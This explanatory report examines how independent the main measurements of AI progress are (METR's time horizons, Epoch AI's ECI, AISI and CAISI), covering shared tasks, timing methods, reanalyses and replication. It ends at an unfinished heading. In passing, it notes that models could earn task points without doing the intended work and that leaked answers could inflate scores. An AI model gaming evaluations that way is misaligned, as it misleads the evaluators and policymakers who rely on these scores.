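# How independent are the main measurements of AI progress? Shared tasks, shared methods and reused data

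## The main measurements of AI progress and what makes two of them independent

Evaluators measure AI progress by giving successive models the same tasks and recording how many each model completes. The scores, plotted against the models' release dates, form a capability series, meaning a set of measurements on one scale that shows a trend over time. Much of the public argument about how fast AI is advancing relies on a few of these series. The best known is the time-horizon chart from METR, a research non-profit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

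Four other bodies publish or pass on widely quoted figures: the research group Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the panel that writes the International AI Safety Report. All five describe fast improvement, and readers often take the agreement as corroboration. The agreement is weaker evidence if the figures rely on the same tasks or methods, and weaker still if some figures reuse the data behind others.

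### Who measures what

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests whether models can carry out software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work without help. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections: HCAST (varied software tasks), RE-Bench (eight-hour problems in machine-learning research) and SWAA (single steps that take a software developer a few seconds). METR assembled the tasks, had people attempt most of them and ran the models, so it relied little on other groups' work. It has since twice revised its task suite, the fixed set of tasks on which it scores models. The three versions are TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1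 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026).

With the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from the update that the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Some of METR's work relies on evidence other than its own tests. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff examined non-public evidence at the AI company Anthropic, which then redacted most of what they had found most informative.

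Epoch AI mainly collects results on benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and scoring, and publishes them in a public database. It runs some of these tests itself and takes the other results from official leaderboards or primary sources. Its list, *Included benchmarks*, has three parts: its own evaluations, such as the mathematics test FrontierMath; outside leaderboards, including METR's time horizons; and scores that AI developers reported for their own models.

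Epoch AI uses its database to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and helped to write it. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover fewer than one in five of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, so the method has to compare models using incomplete data. The scores from outside sources also came from varying set-ups, generally without a common scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.

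AISI, a government organisation set up in 2023, tests models for abilities that affect national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws mostly on its own tests of more than 30 systems, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person an hour or more; by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. AISI also applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks and found that the length of task models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Another headline figure, a gap of four to eight months between open and proprietary models, is based entirely on external data.

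CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It used 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on one scale and put DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American models. This capability lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of the first model from another group that matches it. CAISI runs its own tests, and it built two of the benchmarks, PortBench for software engineering and CTF-Archive-Diamond for hacking challenges. It took most of the others from outside, including FrontierScience, which comes from OpenAI, whose models CAISI was also scoring.

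The International AI Safety Report surveys existing research. About a hundred experts write it, with Bengio as chair, and AISI hosts its secretariat. The first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The panel does no testing or measurement of its own, and its figures on the pace of progress come from other groups, including METR and Epoch AI. The panel's careful reading can make those figures more credible.

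### Time horizons, doubling times and item response theory

To find a model's time horizon, METR first needs a human time for each task, usually from the working times of people who completed it. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, with t for the human time, the curve is:

probability of success = σ(α − β log₂ t)

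Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The fit estimates α and β for each model. A higher α means a stronger model, and a higher β means its success rate falls more sharply as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which α − β log₂ t = 0, so t = 2^(α/β).

If t is in minutes, an invented model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes. The curve gives it a 35% chance on tasks twice that long and a 65% chance on tasks half that long. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 13 minutes. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works, and that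 models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The doubling time is how long it takes the best models' time horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon across all the leading models. Comparing only GPT-2 and o3 gives a doubling time of about six months. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. This comparison is less reliable than the fitted line because it uses only two models, and o3 was above the trend.

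Epoch AI and CAISI use item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from who solved what. Its originators designed it for educational testing, where two pupils may have sat different papers and an examiner still wants to compare them. If enough other pupils sat both papers, their results reveal which paper was harder. The basic formula resembles METR's:

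probability of success = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The slope sets how quickly that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty. CAISI uses the simplest version of the formula, in which every question has a slope of 1, and scales the scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on that scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so under the formula GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

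As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out, CAISI applies the formula to single questions, while Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI also gives each benchmark its own slope. METR's curve belongs to the same family, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the time humans need for it, not on the models' results. Its scale therefore has a unit, minutes of human work, which the other two lack. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the ECI by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point rise on the ECI therefore can't be equated with a ten-point rise on CAISI's scale. The series can be compared only on features they share, such as the order of the models, the date at which a trend bends or a lag in months.

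Joint estimation makes IRT scores less independent, because each model's score depends on the whole table of results, including those of other models. Faulty questions in one benchmark distort the scores of the models that took it, which distorts the estimated difficulty of other benchmarks. The error can then affect the scores of models that were never tested on the faulty questions.

### Inputs that two series can share

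A shared input is anything that two series both depend on. Some shared inputs can carry almost any error from one series into the other, while others carry very little. Ranked roughly from most to least error carried, the shared inputs are results, tasks, the method of timing humans, the software and scaffold, and the models.

Publications that use the same results share any errors in them. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its horizons "directly from METR's own analysis", so the charts on the two websites show a single measurement. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the curve-fitting that restrains extreme estimates. The mistake had affected METR's horizons, and therefore any publication that had copied the affected numbers.

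Nguyen and Fithian fitted more flexible curves to METR's records of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AIs as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so a jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reanalysis, a new computation from the same data. It can expose a fault in the calculation, as theirs did, but any errors in the tasks, the human times and the runs remain. Checking those requires a replication, which collects new data.

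Circular sourcing is counting several reports as separate confirmations when they trace back to one measurement. Readers can do this unintentionally when they lose track of where a figure came from. For the doubling time of 3.6 months, Faisal relied on the news outlet The Information, which was reporting on METR's update. Someone who saw the figure in all three places might think three sources had confirmed it, although only METR had measured anything. The same error is harder to notice with AISI's report, which presents its own cyber trend and also cites METR for the view that time horizons are growing in many other fields. A reader who credits both findings to AISI and then adds METR as a second source has counted METR twice.

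When two series use the same tasks but separate runs, chance variation differs between them, but the peculiarities of the tasks affect both. Kwa and colleagues report that, in their data, tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon at once. For this reason they trusted the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any single model. Two versions of a suite also share the peculiarities of the tasks they have in common. METR (2026) built TH1.1 by removing 15 of the 170 tasks in TH1 and adding 73, so 155 of the 228 tasks, about two thirds, came from the old suite, 53 of them in revised form. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the new suite, compared with 165 with the old one. The new figure fell inside the old confidence interval, but METR cautioned against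 reading much into that. The interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 were not new.

Epoch AI and CAISI overlap in the same way. Both use the GPQA Diamond science questions, the SWE-bench Verified programming problems and questions from the OTIS mock mathematics exams. If the answers have leaked into models' training data, scores will rise in both series even if the models have not become more skilled. CAISI guards against this in part by including tests that developers cannot easily obtain.

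METR and AISI's cyber trend both measure tasks by how long they take humans, so their results depend on how those humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The choice of human can therefore change a time horizon by a factor of ten without changing the doubling time. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate is unchanged. The growth rate is wrong only if that factor varies with task length. Suppose evaluators overestimate long tasks by more than short ones, so that each true doubling of task length is measured as 1.2 doublings. A true doubling time of six months would then appear as five in every series that used the same method.

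AISI, METR, Epoch AI and CAISI all now use Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations that AISI wrote. METR moved to it in January 2026 from its own system, Vivaria. Epoch AI runs its internal tests on it, and CAISI uses the simple agent that comes with it. A serious bug in Inspect could affect measurements from all four organisations. METR's comparison of the two systems suggests that switching ordinarily has a modest effect, with no consistent direction. On the TH1 tasks, the move to Inspect lowered the horizon of GPT-4o from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and that of o3 from 94 to 78, but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Much of this is noise; on the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

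A scaffold can affect scores more than the program that runs it. AISI compared the best outside scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Evaluators who all use Inspect can still choose different scaffolds. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to its scaffold, its instructions to the model and its limits on how much text a model may process.

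All these groups also test many of the same models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few Chinese companies. This is hardly a defect in itself, since independent measurements of the same model should agree. It can mislead only through the choice of which models to test. METR re-estimated just 14 of its 33 earlier models for TH1.1, leaving out some that were no longer available and some that were far from the best of their day, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record. If several evaluators overlooked the same strong model, their charts would all date the advance too late, to the release of that model's successor.

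### Real improvement and shared error

Two series can agree for two quite different reasons, and it helps to write a measurement as a sum:

measured ability = true ability + shared error + the series' own error

When developers find a better way to train models, true ability rises and every sound measurement should rise with it. Measurements that agree for this reason corroborate each other. A shared error, such as leaked answers or a skewed set of tasks, also makes measurements move together, but it weakens their agreement as evidence. Nobody can tell these two causes apart from the charts alone.

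Two measurements of AI progress are dependent if their errors correlate, meaning that one tends to overrate a model, or a year's progress, when the other does. A high correlation between the measurements themselves doesn't show this. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. But GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-5, and any two competent measurements will put them far apart in the same direction, so the correlation would be high even if the evaluators had never heard of each other.

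Whether a measurement is wrong depends on the question it is used to answer. METR scores its tasks automatically, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Suppose models are improving faster at work that a program can check than at other work, and several series measure only checkable work. Those series may all be right about checkable work, and their agreement about it would be sound. But someone who used them to measure progress at office work in general would overestimate it with each series, for the same reason.

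Researchers can separate shared error from improvement by changing an input and checking whether the result holds. Kwa and colleagues did this by applying their method to SWE-bench Verified, which has different tasks and different estimates of human time. The results supported their finding that the time horizon grows exponentially, but not their estimate of how fast. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates for the easier problems were too short.

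### How much a dependent report adds

Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. Suppose n series estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance v, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The average of the n estimates then has an error of variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Fully independent estimates, m in number, would have an average with variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of series, the number of fully independent series that would carry as much information:

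effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four series with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent series. However many series one adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, as Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), a standard treatment of the problem.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 series | 4 series | 10 series | Upper limit |
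|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The limit exists because averaging reduces only the errors specific to each series. If a shared error accounts for 60% of the variance, ρ is 0.6, and that part of the variance remains even after averaging in a hundred more series of the same kind. Adding a single series with different tasks and different human times can improve the estimate more than adding those hundred.

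The formula assumes that all the series are equally precise and that every pair is equally correlated, which is not true of real series. Calculating ρ would require knowing the models' true ability, so for AI measurements it has to be judged from the inputs that two series share. The judgement can differ depending on the claim. For example, two suites timed by the same contractors may have strongly correlated errors about the length of the horizon but weakly correlated errors about the doubling time.

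For a yes-or-no question, likelihood ratios measure how much evidence each report adds. Suppose a type of report appears 60% of the time if AI progress has sped up and 20% of the time if it has not. One such report favours a speed-up by 3:1, so someone who began at even odds should now give it a 75% chance. Two independent reports favour it by 3 × 3, or 9:1, which raises the chance to 90%. Independent here means that, once we know whether progress has sped up, seeing one report doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. The reports may still tend to appear together, because both are more likely if progress has sped up. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have followed the first whether or not progress had sped up, so the odds stay at 3:1.

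Readers often do not know whether the second report is a copy of the first. Suppose the chances are even. If the claim is true, both reports appear with probability 0.36 when they are independent and 0.60 when the second is a copy, an average of 0.48. If the claim is false, those probabilities are 0.04 and 0.20, an average of 0.12. Both reports are therefore four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This 4:1 ratio is much closer to the 3:1 for a single report than to the 9:1 for two independent ones.

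## METR's time-horizon data and the studies that reanalyse it

METR has published doubling times from three versions of its task suite, and all of them show fast exponential growth. Outside analysts have since reanalysed METR's data and have not overturned that finding. But two of these versions, TH1 and TH1.1, share most of their tasks, and the outside analysts used METR's own records of which models solved which tasks.

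### The overlap between TH1 and TH1.1

METR carried 155 tasks over from TH1 into TH1.1 and left 102 of them unchanged. For the other 53, it changed the definition (27 tasks), the estimated human time (13) or both (13), so 129 tasks kept their old human times. The 73 new tasks all came from HCAST, which also supplied more than half of the tasks carried over. METR had left the new tasks out of the original suite and put them through its quality checks later.

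The formula for the effective number of series gives a rough estimate of how much the second suite added. If every task has equal influence on the result and errors from different tasks are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two suites' errors is the number of shared tasks divided by the geometric mean of the suites' sizes, which is √(170 × 228), or about 197. Counting all 155 carried-over tasks as shared gives ρ = 155/197, or 0.79, which makes the two suites worth about 1.1 independent ones. Counting only the 102 unchanged tasks gives ρ = 0.52 and about 1.3 independent suites. The second suite therefore added between an eighth and a third of what an unrelated suite of similar size would have added, and less if METR's way of timing people or scoring solutions introduced errors into both suites.

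METR fitted trends to both suites over three periods. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Since 2023, the horizon has grown about 4.6-fold a year according to TH1 and 6.9-fold according to TH1.1. METR's confidence intervals allow for "an entirely new set of tasks" because METR repeats the whole estimate on many random samples, drawing first from the task families (groups of similar tasks), then from the tasks in each family and then from the runs. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

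The widths of the two intervals allow a rough check on whether chance explains the gap between the suites. If the suites shared no tasks, the gap between 165 and 131 days would be about 1.4 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it could plausibly be chance. With the correlations above, it is two to three times the standard error. The calculation is crude, partly because METR fitted the TH1 trend to 17 leading models and the TH1.1 trend to 11, but it suggests that the added tasks differ from the old ones in a way that affects the trend. METR also thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had added them without a rigid selection rule.

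The new tasks made METR's trend line steeper by lowering time-horizon estimates near its start and raising them near its end. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, to about three and a half minutes each, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

Some readers took the steeper line as confirmation that progress had sped up. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* recalled that METR's early hint of a speed-up in 2024 had relied on six data points, and continued: "Now the update confirms". METR had measured many more models by then, and these were new evidence about the trend. But TH1 already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 when METR applied it to those models. TH1.1 shortened this to 89 days, mainly because METR had revised the task suite, most of which it kept.

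TH1.1 did improve the estimates for individual models. METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of the 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1.

### Why both suites give 196 days

Over the whole period from 2019, the two suites give almost exactly the same doubling time. This is the least informative agreement in the table, even though it looks like the best. Both trends use the same TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR never ran those models on TH1.1. Doing so would have required large changes to the scaffold. METR describes the TH1.1 trend as a hybrid.

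Those three models are the oldest in the data and have by far the shortest horizons, so they largely determine the slope. For example, GPT-2, released in February 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds in both trends. Claude Opus 4.5 came out just over 81 months later, with a horizon of 289 minutes on TH1 and 320 minutes on TH1.1. The horizon therefore doubled 13.1 times between the two models on TH1 and 13.2 times on TH1.1, which gives doubling times of 6.2 and 6.1 months.

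METR lowered the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. In the little over 32 months between that model and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times according to the old figures and 6.5 times according to the new ones, so the doubling time falls from 5.6 months to 5.0. The same change to the suite changes the doubling time by about 12% over this period, compared with about 1% over the longer one.

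TH1.1 could therefore hardly have contradicted the long-run figure, however much it changed the recent part of the curve. The points did move a little further from a straight line. But TH1.1 provides almost no evidence about whether the first four years of growth since 2019 hold up on other tasks, because the data for those years still come from TH1.

### TH2, the doubling time of 3.6 months and MCI

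By the spring of 2026, TH1.1 was nearly too easy to measure the best models, as it had no task longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those tasks take people. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

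METR responded with TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that were far longer or more open-ended than those in the original suite. Some of the new tasks call for judgment, and models did worse on those than on coding.

Longer tasks improve the measurement more than any other part of TH2. Without them, a very strong model solves nearly every task, and its time horizon is a guess about how it would do on longer tasks it was never given. Longer tasks also add new evidence, because a model attempting a week-long task can't benefit from peculiarities of TH1.1's shorter ones.

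But METR fitted the doubling time of 3.6 months across both TH1.1 and TH2, so it does not come from the new tasks alone. Combining the suites introduces an error if tasks that take humans the same time are harder for models in one suite than in the other. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, or three doublings a year. If the models at the start of the year have horizons from TH1.1, and those at the end have horizons from TH2 that are 50% too high relative to TH1.1, the year appears to contain 3.6 doublings and the doubling time comes out below 3.4 months. Running the same models on both suites can reveal such a mismatch, provided that the models solve some of the long tasks and fail some of the short ones.

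The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than TH1.1's figure since 2023 but longer than its figure since 2024. It almost equals TH1's figure since 2024, which was 109 days. Whether it looks like an acceleration therefore depends on the figure it is compared with. Judging whether progress has sped up or slowed down between versions requires comparing trends that start in the same year and ideally include the same models.

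With the November update, Kinniment and colleagues also published the modelling method for another measure, the MCI. How much the MCI adds to the time horizon depends on the data METR uses for it, not on its having a separate scale. If it combines the same runs in a different way, the two measures share the same evidence and should agree almost automatically. Including scores from outside benchmarks would make the MCI more independent of the time horizon but bring it closer to the ECI.

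### What happens when others recalculate the horizons

In a note for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry examined the choices that affect the horizons most, beginning with a regularization mistake that METR had just corrected. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat and exaggerated the horizons of strong models. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

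A 20% cut in a time horizon is about a third of a doubling. This matters to anyone quoting the horizon in hours, but it has little effect on a trend that covers six or more doublings.

Barry then showed that improving a model's results can lower its 50% horizon under METR's standard logistic curve. He replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly. With those failures included, the fitted curve is flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Replacing them made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

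Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He tested the fits by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the models' results on that family. The most accurate fit gave every model the same slope, whereas METR gives each model its own.

Barry also removed the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1, which are all public. Leaked answers would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks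 can affect the estimate. He considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction and larger than any of the statistical choices.

Nguyen and Fithian went further with the curve itself. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this with

probability of success = σ(α − β f(log₂ t))

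where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required it never to fall, so longer tasks can't become easier on average, and they used one f and one slope β for all 26 models. The data then determine how human time converts into difficulty. A second version uses IRT. It gives every task its own difficulty, which depends on f, on the family the task belongs to and on a deviation peculiar to the task, so that two one-hour tasks can differ widely.

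Both versions predicted held-out results better than METR's formula with a common slope on all twelve of the two statisticians' accuracy measures. The improvement came mainly from the nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line can't follow that stretch, so it misjudges the models whose horizons lie there. The new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals for some models with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These include the early versions of GPT-4, so the trend since 2023 starts with models in the range where METR's minutes are hardest to interpret. The fits nearly coincide for the strongest models.

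Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to match, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). They matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian concluded that METR may in effect be plotting a general ability score for its task suite, which converts only approximately into human time.

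The correlation of 0.996 adds little corroboration because both sets of numbers come from the same successes and failures. They would have matched just as well if half the tasks had been badly designed. The correlation does show that METR's ranking of the models, and the spacing between them, doesn't depend much on the choice of formula. There is less support for the exponential trend, because Nguyen and Fithian left release dates out of their fits. They wrote that they did not challenge the observed growth, but they didn't confirm it either.

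They also adopted Barry's common slope as their baseline after finding, as he had, that it predicts better than METR's separate slopes. Their result is a check on Barry's calculation, but both analyses used METR's runs, so any peculiarity in those runs would affect both results.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focused on the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. Allowing for their uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but changed the horizons themselves much more. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong. The author asked METR for the data to check this.

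### What a replication would need

The three reanalyses leave little reason to suspect that a statistical error created the exponential trend, but they cannot rule out faults in the underlying data. If an automatic scorer passes a broken solution, METR's data record a success, and every later analysis of those data will count it as one. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful and well measured. They test only how human time relates to difficulty.

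Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR dropped or rewrote tasks because their descriptions were confusing, because models could easily earn the points without doing the intended work, or because the scoring contained errors. Finding such faults requires reading the tasks, and outsiders can read only 34 of the 228 in TH1.1. METR keeps the others private to stop them from leaking into training data, so only METR can fully inspect the measurement.

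More runs of the same tasks would not help much, because a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If a model's repeated runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. The number of different tasks therefore matters far more than the number of attempts.

A proper replication would therefore start with new tasks, preferably from people outside METR who had decided in advance which kinds of work to include. They would have to recruit and time their own testers, write their own scoring programs and run the models again. METR has done something similar for other fields of work and found exponential trends there too, although the horizons differed greatly. In one of those fields, video understanding, METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success, so a time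 horizon meant little. A replication can fail to give a usable horizon, and recalculating the software data could not have predicted that.

Developers also retire old models, so anyone who starts a new task suite now can measure only the models still available. Their trend will cover a shorter period, which is enough to check the recent doubling time but not the one since 2019.

The number of tasks also limits what a replication could show. If another group built a suite of 228 entirely new tasks and obtained a confidence interval as wide as TH1.1's, the two groups' doubling times could easily differ by up to a third through chance, even if both were measuring exactly the same growth. A result of 165 days, for example, would be compatible with METR's 131. Such a replication could show that a doubling time was wrong by a factor of two, but not whether TH1 or TH1.1 was closer to the truth.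 Halving the margin would take about four times as many tasks in both suites.

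## Human completion times as a shared unit of measurement

The reanalyses of METR's data mostly took its human completion times as given. Those times convert models' successes and failures into minutes. Other researchers have begun to use them, or METR's method for producing them, to put more benchmarks on the same scale. Some kinds of error in the times could therefore lead several series to agree on the same wrong rate of progress.

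### How METR assigns a time to a task

METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. On average they have about five years of experience, and most studied at one of the world's top 100 universities. For an HCAST task, they get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task usually gets about four attempts.

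METR calculates a task's human time by dropping the failed attempts and taking the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours, the task's human time is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary mean would be 70. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts the models' results better.

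Dropping failures removes a lot of data. For TH1, about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable successes. Kwa and colleagues argued that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of relevant expertise. METR's pay scheme added to the failures, because contractors could earn more by giving up early and moving to an easier task.

METR assigned times to its other two collections differently. For SWAA, its own employees answered the questions in a web app that left out the time for general instructions and stopped timing when they chose an answer. RE-Bench tasks have no completion times. METR gives each one eight hours by definition, and counts an AI's run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

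Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, have such estimates. These include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks. METR had measured times for six tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and has them for five in TH1.1. Those five may be the RE-Bench tasks, since TH1.1 also has five of those. If so, METR has not measured how long people take to complete any task of eight hours or more.

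### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

Suppose that a task truly takes people t minutes, and that METR's procedure gives it

measured time = k × t^b

The factor k is an error that affects every task in the same proportion. The exponent b is 1 if the error doesn't depend on the length of the task, and above 1 if the procedure stretches long tasks more than short ones. In logarithms,

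log₂(measured time) = log₂ k + b log₂ t

A time horizon is itself a task length, so the same formula converts true horizons into measured ones. The factor k leaves the doubling time alone, because adding log₂ k to every point shifts the trend line without tilting it. If b is not 1, each true doubling of the horizon appears as b doublings, and so

measured doubling time = true doubling time / b

If b = 1.2, a true doubling time of 5 months appears as about 4.2 months. If three groups write their own tasks and run the models separately but all time people by this procedure, they will all measure horizons growing 7.4-fold a year, when the true figure is 5.3-fold.

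This timing error can't be detected from how well METR's curve fits the data. Using the measured times only changes the curve's slope from β to β/b and shifts α to match, so the curve predicts every success and failure as well as before. METR's confidence intervals don't account for the error either, because resampling replaces one mistimed task with another that is mistimed in the same way.

An exponent of 1.2 would mean overestimating a 10-hour task by 2.5 times as much as a 6-minute one. Experts who had to guess how long a day's work takes could easily be wrong by that much.

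SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are a real example of an error that depends on task length, because the annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. If their low estimates for the easiest problems explained the whole gap between the 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified and the 143-day doubling time on METR's tasks, b would have to be about 2, meaning that a fourfold range of contractor times would appear as a sixteenfold range in the annotations.

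Knowing the code saves the largest share of time on small jobs. On one issue in METR's own software, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On a harder one, a maintainer took 20 minutes and a contractor 113, so maintainer time quadrupled while contractor time rose by only 40%. Two issues are too few to establish an exponent relating the two times, and the contractor's solution to the harder issue still needed changes. But the results suggest that switching from newcomers to experienced staff would change the growth rate as well as the level.

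In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) judged that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency mattered most. Using one convention consistently keeps the choice of convention from affecting the doubling time only if that choice changes human times by the same proportion on short and long tasks.

### The direction of the likely biases

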